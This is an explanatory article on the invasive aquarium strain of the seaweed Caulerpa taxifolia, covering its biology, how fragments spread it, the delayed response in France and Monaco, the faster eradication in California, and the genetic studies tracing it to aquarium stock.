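# Caulerpa taxifolia in the Mediterranean and California: slow response, fast response, and what they show about AI harms that copy themselves

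## What is Caulerpa taxifolia, and how does a small patch become an invasion?

In 1984 *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed, covered about one square metre of the seabed off Monaco. Over the following years it spread along the coasts of seven Mediterranean countries. In June 2000 divers found about 1,000 square metres of the same seaweed in a lagoon at Carlsbad, California. Agencies and private bodies removed all of it and declared it eradicated in 2006.

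*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a bright green alga with feathery fronds, native to warm seas including the Caribbean, Indonesia, Hawaii and parts of Australia. In its home waters it rarely attracts attention. The biologist Linda Walters, in *Ecology and Management of the Invasive Marine Macroalga Caulerpa taxifolia*, describes isolated individuals on reef flats or a narrow band just below the low-tide line, and the University of Hawaii's *Caulerpa taxifolia* fact sheet lists it as a native with no invasive tendencies there. The trouble in Monaco and Carlsbad came from one particular form, the aquarium strain: a cold-tolerant form that spreads by cloning, which European public aquariums grew as decoration and passed from one to another. (Its wild origin was for years a matter of dispute.)

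### One cell, and what happens when it breaks

Each individual is a single cell. Ranjan, Townsley and colleagues (2015), in *An Intracellular Transcriptomic Atlas of the Giant Coenocyte Caulerpa taxifolia*, count it among the largest single-celled organisms known, and Varela-Álvarez, Gómez Garreta and colleagues (2012), in *Mediterranean Species of Caulerpa Are Polyploid with Smaller Genomes*, give a record length of 2.8 metres. A thin layer of living material inside the outer wall contains many nuclei and the chloroplasts that carry out photosynthesis, according to the Caulerpa Working Group's *National Management Plan for the Genus Caulerpa* (2004), a draft written for the United States government. Strands of wall material brace the cell from within, but no partitions divide it.

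The cell nevertheless has recognisable parts. A runner called the stolon grows along the seabed, anchored by thin root-like threads called rhizoids, and fronds rise from it to catch the light. Most seaweeds take nutrients only from the water, but *Caulerpa* also draws them from the sediment through its rhizoids, which helps it where the water is poor in nutrients. It can grow very densely. At Cap Martin, three kilometres from Monaco, Meinesz and Hesse measured stands equivalent to 8,225 fronds and 244 metres of stolon per square metre of seabed (*Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale*, 1991).

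*Caulerpa*'s body has no internal partitions, so any cut opens the whole organism to the sea, but it seals a wound in less than a minute. When the seal fails, as Walters saw in laboratory cuttings, the contents ooze out within about a minute and leave an empty, colourless wall. A broken piece that seals successfully still has its own nuclei and chloroplasts. It grows new rhizoids, then a new stolon, which sends up fronds. From here on, "fragment" means a broken piece that can root and grow into a new colony.

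Very small fragments can regrow. In experiments on Hawaiian algae, one-centimetre pieces survived and produced new rhizoids and stolons (runners). Walters and three co-workers later got regrowth from pieces of frond only four millimetres long, with new growth visible in two or three days, and every 20-millimetre piece of frond survived. Pieces of bare stolon did worse and needed to be 15 to 20 millimetres long. None of these tests used the aquarium strain from the Mediterranean. For that strain, the Global Invasive Species Database's *Caulerpa taxifolia* (2025) profile gives a minimum of about one square centimetre, so a centimetre is a fair working figure for both. The Caulerpa Working Group cites a laboratory result in which a single frond became a new individual in ten days in water at 25 °C.

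Cuttings do better in laboratory tanks than in the sea. The best field test comes from a sheltered bay on the south coast of Elba, where Ceccherelli and Cinelli (1999), in *The role of vegetative fragmentation in dispersal of the invasive alga*, scattered 15-centimetre fragments beside a seagrass bed, at depths of three and ten metres, on three dates in each season. After a month, about 37% of the summer fragments had taken hold, compared with 15% in spring, 6% in autumn and 1% in winter. The fragments were large, each with stolon, fronds and rhizoids, so smaller ones may well do worse. But the researchers could not follow the pieces that drifted off, and some of those may have rooted elsewhere. Even a rate well below the summer figure would be high, because a passing boat can break off many fragments at once.

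### Anchors, nets and fish tanks

The alga mostly needs help from people to travel far in one step. On its own, it spreads as its stolon creeps outward. Storms also break off fragments, and currents carry some of them away. Fragments usually sink, although a coat of mucus or smaller algae can keep them afloat.

Boats are the obvious carriers of the alga. In *Anchors aweigh*, West, Barnes and colleagues (2007) lowered anchors into beds of it in Australia and found that 82% tore fragments loose, whether they were sand or rock anchors. Chains pulled up larger clumps than ropes did. The anchor is then stored in a dark, damp locker, where tangled seaweed dries out slowly. Fishing nets spread fragments in much the same way. According to the Global Invasive Species Database, new outbreaks in the Mediterranean clustered around ports and moorings. By 1990, a colony near Toulon, 150 kilometres from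 Monaco, covered about ten square metres and had some twenty small patches around it.

Sources disagree about how long a fragment survives out of water. A fact sheet from Spain's environment ministry (MITECO, 2013) gives ten days in humid conditions. Ceccherelli and Cinelli cite earlier work in which fragments lived for several days in the dark and damp. But when West and colleagues left clumps in the air, most of the shaded ones survived an hour and none survived three days, whatever their size. They used Australian algae, and the aquarium strain may be hardier, though how wet the clump stays probably matters as much. Ten days looks like an upper limit for a well-soaked clump, not a typical survival time. An hour is still long enough for a boat to carry a fragment on its anchor from one bay to the next.

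Aquariums can also start an invasion, even on a coast that no infested boat has visited. A public aquarium that pumps seawater through its tanks and back into the sea can release fragments, and a hobbyist can empty a tank into a lagoon. Walters thinks this kind of dumping caused most, if not all, of the major invasions, though in California nobody was caught doing it and the evidence is genetic similarity and what aquarium owners keep. Owners like *Caulerpa* because it is pretty, removes nutrients from the water, multiplies easily and is hard to kill, and the last two traits also help it invade. It is also sold by post. Walters and colleagues bought twelve *Caulerpa* species online from sellers in Great Britain and 25 American states, about half of which have no coast. Only one purchase was *C. taxifolia*, and genetic analysis showed that it came from Caribbean stock, not the aquarium strain.

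### Why so little eats it

The alga contains a toxin called caulerpenyne, which is only moderately active while the alga is whole. When the tissue is bitten or torn, enzymes convert caulerpenyne within seconds into more toxic substances, so slow feeders such as sea urchins are affected most. Tropical parrotfish and surgeonfish have adapted and graze on *Caulerpa*, but few animals in temperate seas can. At Cap Martin in July 1990, Meinesz and Hesse found light grazing marks on fewer than 5% of fronds.

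Some animals do eat the alga, but they are of little use for controlling it. The salema, a Mediterranean bream, eats some and may become unsafe for people to eat as a result. Two native sea slugs also feed on it, but slowly, and the Caulerpa Working Group warns that their feeding breaks off pieces that can start new colonies. In the Mediterranean, the alga's toxin level is lowest in winter and spring and rises steeply in early summer, when fragments root best.

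### What set the aquarium strain apart

Accounts of the invasion usually say that the aquarium strain is larger than wild tropical algae, tolerates cold better, and does not reproduce sexually. Many add that it contains more toxin. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The most visible difference is size. Meinesz and Hesse measured fronds of up to 62 centimetres, while the tropical specimens and published records they consulted averaged 2 to 10 centimetres. The strain often doesn't grow this large, partly because frond length depends on surroundings. In thin, well-lit stands between five and ten metres deep at Monaco and Cap Martin, the fronds were only 5 to 10 centimetres long. The longest fronds grew in deeper water or in crowded stands where fronds competed for light. In California, the longest frond on record was under 25 centimetres.

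Cold tolerance mattered more, because without it the tropical alga would have died in its first Mediterranean winter. In laboratory tests summarised by the Caulerpa Working Group, Mediterranean fragments died somewhere between 9 and 10 °C, survived without growing from 10 to 12.5 °C, and produced new stolons once the water reached 15 °C. MITECO puts the lethal limit lower, at 7 °C. Winter water at Monaco usually stays at 11 °C or above, which is warmer than either limit. It is less clear whether this hardiness was special to the strain. Wild algae from Moreton Bay, in subtropical Australia, recovered fully from four to six weeks at 11 °C, which suggests that some wild populations already had the trait and that decades in heated tanks did not create it.

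It took longer to establish that the strain does not reproduce sexually. In 1991 Meinesz and Hesse suspected that it did, because they had seen tiny individuals scattered within ten metres of dense round colonies and thought that only fertilised eggs settling nearby could explain the pattern. Later observers found that the Mediterranean algae release male gametes and never female ones, and Varela-Álvarez and colleagues cite genetic sequences that support the same conclusion. The tiny individuals were presumably fragments, and the Mediterranean colonies descended from the Monaco patch are therefore, in effect, all clones of one male.

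The alga produces no seeds and leaves no fertilised eggs in the sand, which helps anyone trying to remove it. A seabed without living fragments will stay clear until a new one arrives. But fragments can survive out of sight. In one Australian experiment, 35% of *Caulerpa* samples were still alive after 17 days completely buried in sediment.

### Posidonia, the seagrass people feared for

Much of the alarm in France concerned *Posidonia oceanica*, a seagrass (a flowering plant that lives under the sea). Its meadows cover large areas of the Mediterranean seabed. Fish and invertebrates spawn, grow up, feed and shelter in them.

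The aquarium strain enters such a meadow from the edges, where the seagrass rhizomes catch drifting fragments. By late 1990 it had grown so thickly over parts of the beds at Cap Martin that only the tips of the *Posidonia* leaves still reached the light, and the covered parts had turned a very pale green. Meinesz and Hesse considered this a threat to sparse *Posidonia* beds and to beds of a second seagrass, *Cymodocea nodosa*, but did not claim that the alga would destroy dense meadows. According to CIESM's *Caulerpa taxifolia (M. Vahl) C. Agardh*, an entry in the Mediterranean science commission's atlas of exotic seaweeds, the alga grows on every kind of seabed except unstable sand and dense *Posidonia*. People often overlooked that exception in the public argument, and the extent of the damage is still disputed.

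### Detection, response and the cost of waiting

Two intervals determine how large an invader has grown by the time anyone acts. The detection lag runs from its arrival to its recognition as an invader, and the response delay runs from that recognition to the first action to remove or contain it. The detection lag can continue after someone first sees the invader. An aquarium employee noticed the alga below the Monaco museum in 1984, but marine biologists from Nice did not dive there to identify it until August 1989, when it already formed an unbroken carpet from 5 to 35 metres down.

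The action can aim for eradication or containment. Eradication means removing every living part of the invader from a defined area, so that it can grow back only if it is introduced again. Containment means keeping the invader within the area it already occupies. Successful eradication needs funding only for the removal and some years of checking afterward, while containment needs funding for as long as the invader is there.

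Anything that multiplies, whether a weed, a virus or a computer worm, takes less work to remove early. Waiting leaves more to remove in more places, some of them not yet found. A larger infestation also offers more chances to miss a piece, and each missed piece can undo the work. Removing this alga takes heavy labour even at the start. The Global Invasive Species Database lists hand clearance at between less than one and about three square metres per diver per hour, and records success on a French patch of 3.4 square metres. A Croatian team, reported in Williams and Grosholz (2002), in *International Caulerpa taxifolia Conference Proceedings*, needed 130 hours of diving to pull up a colony of about 20 square metres. In the summer of 2001 divers found another colony, of about 100 square metres, 200 metres away. The Caulerpa Working Group concluded that invasive *Caulerpa* grows too fast for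 affordable control unless it is eradicated quickly. Meinesz and Hesse thought eradication at Monaco would have been possible at the very beginning, but by 1991 they already considered it futile.

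## Why did the Mediterranean authorities act so late?

In 1984 one diver could have pulled up the whole patch off Monaco in about an hour. The people who knew about it worked directly above, at the Oceanographic Museum, which kept the alga in its tropical tanks and was then run by the diver and film-maker Jacques-Yves Cousteau. Meinesz and Hesse later learned that the staff had left the patch alone because they thought it would not survive its first winter.

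That was a sensible guess about a tropical seaweed, and it was easy to check. A diver in the spring of 1985 would have found the patch alive. The aquarium employee who first noticed the alga said it then spread gradually over the seabed in front of the museum. Divers also saw it at Cap Martin, in French waters, from 1987. Nobody told the biologists at the University of Nice until 1989, when some of the museum's own divers did. The detection lag therefore lasted five years, although several people had seen the alga and at least one knew what it was.

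The biologist Alexandre Meinesz first raised the alarm in 1989, as he writes in *Killer Algae*. Some accounts, including a promotional text for the book, wrongly say he found the patch in 1984 and was ignored from then on. The date matters because the patch was growing fast. If it grew at a steady rate from one square metre in 1984 to the hectare (10,000 square metres) that Meinesz found in 1989, its area multiplied by about six every year. On that assumption it covered roughly 250 square metres in 1987, a quarter of what divers later found at Carlsbad. Removal would have cost least in the years before any government heard of the problem.

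### The first warnings, 1989 to 1991

Meinesz, a professor at Nice who specialised in *Caulerpa*, dived below the museum in August 1989 and warned the Monegasque and French authorities. He is also the main witness to what happened next, which he described in *Killer Algae* (1999), in *Chronology of an Invasion*, a timeline for the American television series NOVA, and to the journalist Farrar for *Green menace in a sea of red tape* (2000). In Farrar's version, officials in France and Monaco each replied that the alga lay outside their jurisdiction. Meinesz began to doubt his own conclusions and, like the museum staff five years earlier, wondered whether the coming winter would kill it.

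The alga survived. Meinesz had asked diving clubs to look out for it around Monaco, and in July 1990 divers reported it at Cap Martin. He found scattered patches there, none more than a metre across, and marked some with stakes. By November the marked patches were two to three metres across, so their area had grown at least fourfold in four months. The alga already formed an almost continuous strip more than 800 metres long on the cape's eastern side. In September Meinesz dived at the small colony near Toulon. A few newspaper articles appeared, he wrote his first letters to the French authorities, and the museum's management played down the threat in the press.

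The accounts differ on some details. According to Farrar, a student alerted Meinesz in 1989, and Meinesz found the first French colony in the spring of 1990, a kilometre from Monaco. According to the 1991 paper, museum divers made the first report and other divers made the second, and Meinesz searched French waters next to Monaco in February 1990 and found nothing. Meinesz's timeline also says the journal accepted that paper in February 1991, but the paper lists a submission date in March and an acceptance date in May. These differences barely change the story, but Meinesz's memory for dates was not perfect, and he was describing a fight in which he took part.

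In April 1991 Meinesz flew to Paris to see an official at the environment ministry. He told Farrar that she agreed the alga was strange but said the ministry had many other problems. Meinesz presents this simply as official neglect, but his own timeline describes the file he handed over as a list of studies to undertake urgently. The paper he was then publishing with Hesse already called eradication futile. It recommended mapping the alga, studying its growth, competition and toxins, treating the water that aquariums discharge, and adopting an international law against similar accidents. An official who read the paper carefully would have found a serious warning but no request to remove the alga.

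Experts had advised against attempting eradication, but eight months later, in December 1991, scientists from Nice, Marseille, Pisa and Trento met and called for it. Eradication was harder by then. The alga around Monaco and Cap Martin had spread from about three hectares to 30, and *Spread of the introduced tropical green alga Caulerpa taxifolia in northern Mediterranean* (Meinesz, de Vaugelas and Hesse, 1993) lists French colonies as far as 370 kilometres to the west.

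They also made a more modest proposal, to ban boats from anchoring along the two kilometres of coast where the alga was thickest. Meinesz thought this might contain the alga, since it seemed to spread only by fragments. By late 1991 that was probably too hopeful, because colonies were already growing at Toulon, Le Lavandou and near the Spanish border. But the ban would have cut off the largest source of fragments with few drawbacks. French prefects, the state's representatives in each département, had the power to issue one, and in the Var they later banned anchoring at infested sites. Monaco would have had to do the same in its own waters.

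### Monitoring, bans and meetings, 1992 to 1998

The table shows the known extent of the alga alongside the measures in place. The areas up to 1996 come from Meinesz's publications and timeline. The last one comes from GIS Posidonie, a Marseille research group that wrote a synthesis for coastal officials in 2000 with state and European money. Meinesz co-wrote the synthesis. The larger figures are affected areas, which include the bare seabed between colonies, and other researchers later disputed how much the alga covered.

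| End of year | Known extent | Measures since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 m² at Monaco | None |
| 1989 | 1 ha at Monaco | None |
| 1990 | About 3 ha at Monaco and Cap Martin, 10 m² near Toulon | None |
| 1991 | 30 ha around Monaco, small colonies further west | Leaflets for boaters and divers |
| 1992 | Over 400 ha, with colonies in Italy and Majorca | Four commissions, a monitoring programme, a Catalan ban |
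| 1994 | 1,500 ha, with colonies in Croatia | French ban on sale and use, European research |
| 1996 | 5,000 ha | Second European research programme |
| 2000 | 8,000 to 10,000 ha in six countries | French five-year plan |

Part of the jump between 1991 and 1992 must reflect better searching, since people were now looking for the alga along the whole coast.

Meinesz gives the leaflets too little credit. From 1991 campaigners distributed more than 200,000 leaflets, posters and videos a year, in eight languages, asking people to report the alga and to put any fragments in a bin on land. According to GIS Posidonie, members of the public who had seen this material reported 99% of the known colonies, and more than 70% of the newly reported ones covered less than 20 square metres. A few divers can remove a colony of that size, but in the early 1990s no public body in France was responsible for doing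 so.

At the start of 1992 the French Ministry of the Sea asked for a meeting at Ifremer, the national institute for marine research. According to Ifremer's own account, *Suivi de l'expansion de l'algue Caulerpa taxifolia* (Belsher, 2000), the meeting settled on monitoring. Ifremer wanted to know how large the invasion was, how deep it went, how fast it grew and how to limit it. In the European programmes that followed, it agreed to search waters too deep for divers, map the main colonies, study growth and competition, and build a video library. It also thought it essential to watch the original site at Monaco closely for early signs of decline that might help with control later, but the programme had no provision for removing the alga.

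Four commissions followed between February and October 1992, and four ministers visited the Côte d'Azur. Meinesz writes that none of this led to a decision to control the spread, and I know of no official account that contradicts him.

Meanwhile, the alga reached other countries. In June 1992 divers found it at Imperia, in Italy, and the Catalan weekly El Temps (1992) put that patch at 1,000 square metres, about the size of the one at Carlsbad. It reached Majorca by September 1992, Sicily and Elba in 1993, and Croatia in 1994. Each new country found the alga while it was still local and had Monaco's example to learn from. Italy had no law on introduced species and no rule on this one. Croatia had none either, but it organised a regional control campaign. Spain went furthest in law. Catalonia banned the alga in 1992, before France did, and the central government and several other regions followed.

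France banned *Caulerpa taxifolia* on 4 March 1993, three and a half years after Meinesz's first dive. The order prohibited its sale, purchase, use and release at sea, and required a prefect's permission to collect or transport it. That summer a deputy asked whether the alga threatened the oyster beds of the Atlantic coast (Bireau 1993, *Question écrite n° 3713*), and the environment minister pointed to the order and to new research money. The ban could do nothing about the hectares already growing, but it did address the real risk of new releases from aquariums. In 1992 divers at Les Lecques, between Toulon and Marseille, had found a colony growing on dead tropical corals, which suggests that someone had emptied an aquarium there. Enforcement was weak, and in 2000 many aquarium shops still sold the alga.

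The meetings that followed produced appeals and recommendations, none of them binding on governments. In December 1994, at the end of the first European research programme, the scientists issued a joint appeal from Barcelona, writing that they had done the research and given the warning, and that governments now had to act. In March 1995 the committee that oversees the Bern Convention, a European treaty on wildlife, recommended eradication wherever it was still possible, starting with protected areas. In July 1996 the countries of the Barcelona Convention, which covers pollution and wildlife in the Mediterranean, approved a scientific workshop on the alga. It took place 20 months later, from 18 to 20 March 1998, at Heraklion in Crete, according to UNEP's *Report of the Workshop on Invasive Caulerpa Species in the Mediterranean* (1998). Scientists representing 19 countries agreed on 11 recommendations.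 They called for every affected country to adopt a strategy for slowing the spread, and for a ban on keeping any *Caulerpa* except the common Mediterranean species, *C. prolifera*.

The turning point in France, to the extent there was one, was a closed workshop that the Academy of Sciences held in March 1997 at the environment ministry's request. The Socialist politician Ségolène Royal asked for the proceedings to be made public (Royal 1997, *Question écrite n° 50402*), but the parliamentary record shows no reply. The participants concluded that eradication was no longer a credible aim and that only sites of exceptional value justified intervention. Ministers approved a five-year plan on that basis in April 1998, with a budget of about five million francs (roughly 760,000 euros).

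### What ministers told deputies

Members of the French parliament can put written questions to ministers, who publish their replies. The replies on *Caulerpa* are the best official record of what the government thought, and they do not depend on Meinesz's memory.

The environment minister, Dominique Voynet, answered Giran's *Question écrite n° 3273* in December 1997. She said that the invasion was extremely rapid and still poorly understood, and that five years of experiments had produced no satisfactory tool for stopping the alga from colonising new areas. Her ministry was preparing a plan to predict the spread and assess the risks. In February 1998, the agriculture and fisheries minister replied to Aschieri's *Question écrite n° 7239*. He urged great caution about claims of damage and saw no substantial harm to fishing so far. Fishermen around Menton disagreed, and some claimed to have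 lost half their catch.

André Aschieri, a Green deputy from the Alpes-Maritimes, had sent the environment ministry a similar question on the same day. The ministry took seven months to answer his *Question écrite n° 7240*, and its answer set out what the state had spent. The ministry had contributed 500,000 francs for 1992 to 1994 and 400,000 for 1996 and 1997, about 137,000 euros altogether, to a programme of experiments and research that also received larger European grants.

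In January 1999 Aschieri lost patience and accused the administration of inertia in the National Assembly (*Question au Gouvernement n° 1072*). He complained that people at the Monaco museum kept saying that nobody knew how ecosystems containing the alga would age. The minister, Voynet, had said almost exactly the same in her two written replies. She now answered that pulling the alga up or covering it with copper-treated plastic had worked only on a few tens of square metres. Meinesz's timeline records a motion that month for a parliamentary inquiry into the controversy and the slow national response. Aschieri spoke of a bill that he and three colleagues had just tabled, so the two descriptions may refer to different texts.

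The ministry gave its frankest reply on 24 December 2001, almost three years after Demange's *Question écrite n° 26364*. It wrote that public authorities could not effectively stop the alga across the Mediterranean, but could try to slow its overall spread and control it locally. It added that new fragments could reach a site even after complete eradication there, and compared the work to a gardener endlessly weeding the same plot.

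By 2001 eradication was impractical, at least with the methods that French divers had. Even if the alga covered only a tenth of the 8,000 hectares in the lower estimate, clearing it by hand at three square metres an hour, the best rate on record, would have taken more than two and a half million hours of diving. Meinesz and his allies had reached the same conclusion. GIS Posidonie wrote in 2000 that eradicating every colony was no longer realistic, and asked for a strategy to slow the spread. The two sides still disagreed about how much effort to put into slowing it. The ministry had some reason for restraint. It thought that natural factors might eventually halt the expansion, and the later collapse of many colonies fits that view better than Meinesz's forecast of unlimited spread.

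In 1990 the same statement would have been much harder to defend. The known alga then covered about three hectares, nearly all of it at Monaco and Cap Martin. Clearing it by hand would have taken 10,000 hours of diving at the best rate, which 20 divers could manage in a year. At the Croatian team's much slower rate it would have taken nearly 200,000 hours, and the alga would have spread faster than the divers could clear it. It also grew down to 35 metres, where dives have to be short, and some colonies had probably not been found. Attempting full eradication in 1990 would therefore have been a gamble, perhaps a poor one, but divers could have slowed the invasion. In December, three patches of one to three square metres were growing near Cap Martin, at a spot where a survey in May had found nothing. Divers could have cleared those in a day or two, along with the ten square metres near Toulon.

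### What held them up

The border between France and Monaco explains only part of the delay. It may account for the first year, when the only confirmed colony lay off Monaco. From July 1990 the alga was also growing in French waters, where French officials could act without anyone's permission. But France still could not clear the parent colony or make the museum change how it ran its tanks, from which Meinesz and Hesse thought fragments were probably still escaping. If Monaco did nothing, France would have had to clear Cap Martin repeatedly.

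France had no law on the introduction of non-native species until February 1995, and Monaco still had none in 2000. France had accepted a general obligation to control such introductions under the Bern Convention of 1979, but no agency had the task of carrying it out. This gap in the law only partly explains the delay. The 1993 ban rested on a nature protection act of 1976, so ministers could have issued it in 1990 or even in 1984, and Croatia responded without a law. The deeper problem was that no single body was clearly responsible for the alga. The ministries for the environment, the sea and fisheries were all involved, as were Ifremer and the prefects. When ministers finally adopted a plan in 1998, its first item was a meeting to decide what each ministry would do and how much it would pay.

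Funding followed the same pattern. The first substantial money arrived in December 1992, when the European Union funded 125 researchers in 25 laboratories. Research grants take time to win and come with research aims, so they are a poor way to pay for divers at short notice. Farrar describes the attempts at removal, a few of which had help from the French and Spanish navies, as piecemeal, and the alga grew back in the cleared areas. *El Temps* reported in October 1992 that several French colonies had already gone, but it placed them east of Nice, where the largest colonies were still growing. Removal was steadier in the national park at Port-Cros, where the ministry helped pay for finding and destroying new fragments as they arrived.

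Officials put research before removal partly for financial reasons and partly out of conviction. They reasonably wanted to know whether the alga did serious damage before they spent much on it, but some of their questions could be answered only by letting it grow. Learning how a seabed ages under *Caulerpa*, for example, means leaving the alga there for years. Removing a small patch requires knowing only that the alga does not belong there, that it is spreading, and that a broken piece can regrow. Meinesz knew all of this by the end of 1990. Researchers also tended to put research first, and Meinesz himself took a list of studies to Paris.

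The effect of the press is harder to judge. Journalists called the plant the "killer alga", and Meinesz used the name for the title of his book, *Killer Algae*, though he points out in it that the plant has never killed anyone. His paper with Hesse had warned that its toxins might build up in fish and make them unsafe to eat. By 2000 nobody had shown any danger to human health, as GIS Posidonie acknowledged. The overstatement gave officials an easy reply. In 2001 the ministry said the plant was not the killer alga people had proclaimed, and that other invaders did far more harm but drew less public demand for action. Yet publicity also brought ministers to the coast in 1992, and public reports led to the discovery of nearly every colony.

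In Monaco the alarm seems to have hardened positions. The museum's managers denied that the alga had come from their building and spoke of its benefits. Farrar lists other reassurances from the principality, that the alga had arrived naturally from the Red Sea, that it threatened no other species, and that it grew only in polluted water. A senior scientist there accused Meinesz of stirring up trouble to win funding for his laboratory. Most of these statements survive only in versions that Meinesz supplied, so the originals may have been more careful. The charge about funding had some basis, since Meinesz and his colleagues did receive research money because of the alga. But it had no bearing on whether the alga was spreading, and Meinesz was right that it was.

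Meinesz blames the controversy for using up the time in which containment might have worked. He blames the French government for much of the rest of the delay, but the government came close to agreeing with him about the controversy. In *Question écrite n° 55591*, Aschieri asked it to establish who was responsible. The ministry declined, replying that looking for culprits would needlessly revive arguments that had long weakened the handling of the affair.

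## Where did the alga come from, and did that dispute matter?

Biologists argued for most of the 1990s about where the alga had come from, a question that had to be answered before anyone could be blamed. Meinesz held that it had escaped from the Oceanographic Museum. His opponents, several of them in Monaco, thought it had arrived naturally. Some said it had migrated from the Red Sea, and others said it was a changed form of *Caulerpa mexicana*, a related tropical species already living in the eastern Mediterranean. By 2001 genetic evidence had settled most of the argument in Meinesz's favour, but the alga had by then spread across thousands of hectares.

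### The rival accounts

The case for an escape was circumstantial when Meinesz and Hesse made it in 1991. The museum kept the alga in many tanks and discharged their water into the sea, either continuously or from time to time. The first known patch lay directly below the building, and nobody had recorded the species in the Mediterranean before. But no one had seen the alga escape, and the two biologists had no genetic evidence.

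According to the Red Sea account, *C. taxifolia* came through the Suez Canal, as other species have since the canal opened. Meinesz and Hesse themselves listed the canal among the known routes for foreign algae, and *C. taxifolia* grows in the Red Sea, where a botanist reported it in 1973. But a migrant from Suez should have appeared first off Egypt or Israel, and the alga was first found more than 2,000 kilometres away, beneath an aquarium that grew it.

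The *C. mexicana* account avoided that problem. In February 1995 Chisholm and colleagues collected *C. mexicana* at Messina in Sicily and moved it to tanks in Monaco (*Caulerpa taxifolia in the northwest Mediterranean*, 1995). Five days later the plants began to turn into what looked like typical Mediterranean *C. taxifolia*. They also began producing caulerpenyne, a toxin they had previously lacked. The team, which included Jean Jaubert of Monaco, concluded that the two were forms of one species whose appearance depends on its surroundings. *C. mexicana* had lived in the eastern Mediterranean since 1939, so it could have moved north-west as the water warmed and changed form on the way.

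This idea was reasonable, since botanists working in the Pacific had merged the two species in 1946 and again in 1958, and a specialist who separated them in 1977 relied mainly on the shape of the frond's side branches. But the experiment's result may have a simpler explanation. The aquarium strain had reached Sicily by 1993, so the Messina plants could have been small *C. taxifolia* all along, collected in winter, when the alga's toxin level is low.

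### From Stuttgart to Monaco

Most of what is known about the aquarium route comes from an inquiry by Ulrike Meyer, of the University of Kiel, and Meinesz, in the proceedings *Fourth International Workshop on Caulerpa taxifolia*, edited by Gravez, Ruitton and colleagues (2001). In 1998 Meyer published appeals in German and Dutch aquarium magazines, asking who had kept the alga before 1984. Hobbyists replied with letters, photographs and dried specimens.

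The earliest report described a private tank in Geneva in 1962 or 1963, stocked from Sri Lanka, but those plants could not tolerate water below 20 °C. The important reply came from a hobbyist in Linz am Rhein, Germany, who had dried specimens dated 1969 and 1975. When his tank heater failed, the alga survived at 15 to 17 °C with no sign of decline. In 1969 or 1970 he gave pieces to other aquarists and public aquariums, chiefly the Wilhelma, Stuttgart's zoo and botanical garden. The Wilhelma later passed the alga to public aquariums in Nancy and Paris, and it reached the museum in Monaco in 1983 or 1984.

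Parts of this chain are weak. The Wilhelma has no records of the alga's arrival, so the link from Linz to Stuttgart depends on the hobbyist's memory. Meyer and Meinesz date the first evidence of cold tolerance to 1975 in their summary and to 1969 in their conclusions. The date the alga reached Monaco is also uncertain. In 1991 an aquarium employee told Meinesz and Hesse that the museum had grown it for about fifteen years, which would put its arrival in the mid-1970s, years before anyone noticed a colony outside. If the later date is right, the alga escaped almost as soon as it arrived.

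### How the genetic work decided between them

Most of the genetic studies used a stretch of DNA called the internal transcribed spacer, or ITS, which lies between genes that help build the cell's protein-making machinery. Changes in the spacer do little harm, so they accumulate quickly, and related populations come to have different sequences.

Grant (2015) reviews studies of the alga's origin in *Molecular phylogeography and climate change biology of the invasive green marine macroalgae*. In 1998, Olivier Jousson of the University of Geneva, Meinesz and other colleagues compared Mediterranean plants with plants from five aquariums (three in Europe, one in Japan and one in Hawaii) and with wild plants from the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Mediterranean and aquarium plants had identical ITS sequences, which differed from those of the Caribbean and Pacific plants.

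Jousson's team then checked how much the many copies of the spacer varied within a single plant, and reported the results in the volume edited by Gravez and colleagues. They sequenced three copies from a plant collected at Le Brusc, on the French coast, and three from a plant in the Stuttgart aquarium, and found no variation in either. Copies within a Japanese plant differed at up to seven positions, and copies within Caribbean plants at up to eight. The team suggested that breeding from a few individuals in tanks had made the copies uniform. Later researchers found the same uniformity in a group that included wild Australian algae, so breeding in tanks may not be the cause. The result was modest because the team tested so few plants, but the French and Stuttgart plants did share an unusual uniformity that the tropical plants lacked.

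Olsen and colleagues (1998), in *Mediterranean Caulerpa taxifolia and Caulerpa mexicana (Chlorophyta) are not conspecific*, tested the *C. mexicana* account directly by sequencing the spacer and neighbouring genes in five populations of *C. taxifolia* and four of *C. mexicana*, from inside and outside the Mediterranean. Both the slowly changing genes and the fast-changing spacer clearly separated the two species. Part of the spacer is also 36 units shorter in *C. taxifolia*, which gives a quick test for plants of doubtful identity. Olsen's team left open the possibility that *C. taxifolia* had lived unnoticed in the Mediterranean for longer, and did not endorse the museum account.

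Two proponents of the *C. mexicana* account, Chisholm and Jaubert, then helped to refute it as co-authors of Benzie, Ballment and colleagues (2000), *Genetic variation in the green alga Caulerpa taxifolia (Chlorophyta)*. The study compared variant forms of enzymes, an older and coarser method than sequencing. It also found a deep separation between the two species and concluded that one was unlikely to be a form of the other. It found no genetic distance between the Mediterranean plants and wild *C. taxifolia* from Moreton Bay, near Brisbane. Meinesz had a stake in the answer and co-authored several of the other studies, so agreement from the Monaco researchers is especially persuasive.

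The Australian link was also evidence against a Red Sea origin. In *DNA fingerprints of Caulerpa taxifolia provide evidence for the introduction*, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2001) cut the alga's whole DNA with enzymes that recognise particular short sequences and compared the patterns of fragments. The patterns supported descent from an aquarium strain and showed a close relative at Manly Harbour, in Moreton Bay. In 2002 Famà and colleagues, whose work Grant also reviews, examined a non-coding stretch within a chloroplast gene. It was about 1,000 base pairs long in plants from the Red Sea, the Caribbean and South-East Asia, so an alga that had migrated from the Red Sea should have had this long version. In plants from aquariums, the Mediterranean, Australia and New Caledonia, the stretch was only about 250 base pairs long.

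The Californian plants belonged to the same strain. In *Invasive alga reaches California*, Jousson and colleagues (2000) compared ITS sequences from these plants with those from the Mediterranean, several aquariums and a range of wild populations. Raloff, in *More on California's rogue seaweed*, quotes Jousson as saying that all the sequences from California, the Mediterranean and the aquariums were identical, while Grant calls them nearly identical. The difference hardly affects the conclusion that the Californian plants were aquarium stock.

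### What the genetics could not show

The DNA match does not show which tank the alga came from, because the same clone was growing in Stuttgart, Nancy, Paris and private homes. A hobbyist emptying a tank off Monaco would have left the same sequences in the sea. The match alone also does not show which way the alga travelled, since the museum's plants would have matched even if they had been collected from the sea. The German specimens rule that out because they predate the Monaco patch by fifteen years. The case against the museum in particular still rests on the position of the patch and on what the museum kept in its tanks, which is strong evidence but the same kind that Meinesz had in 1991.

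Nobody knows how the alga escaped, either. Walters says it happened during tank cleaning in 1984, while the Global Invasive Species Database attributes the escape to wastewater. Nobody recorded the escape, and 1984 is only the year someone noticed the alga in the sea.

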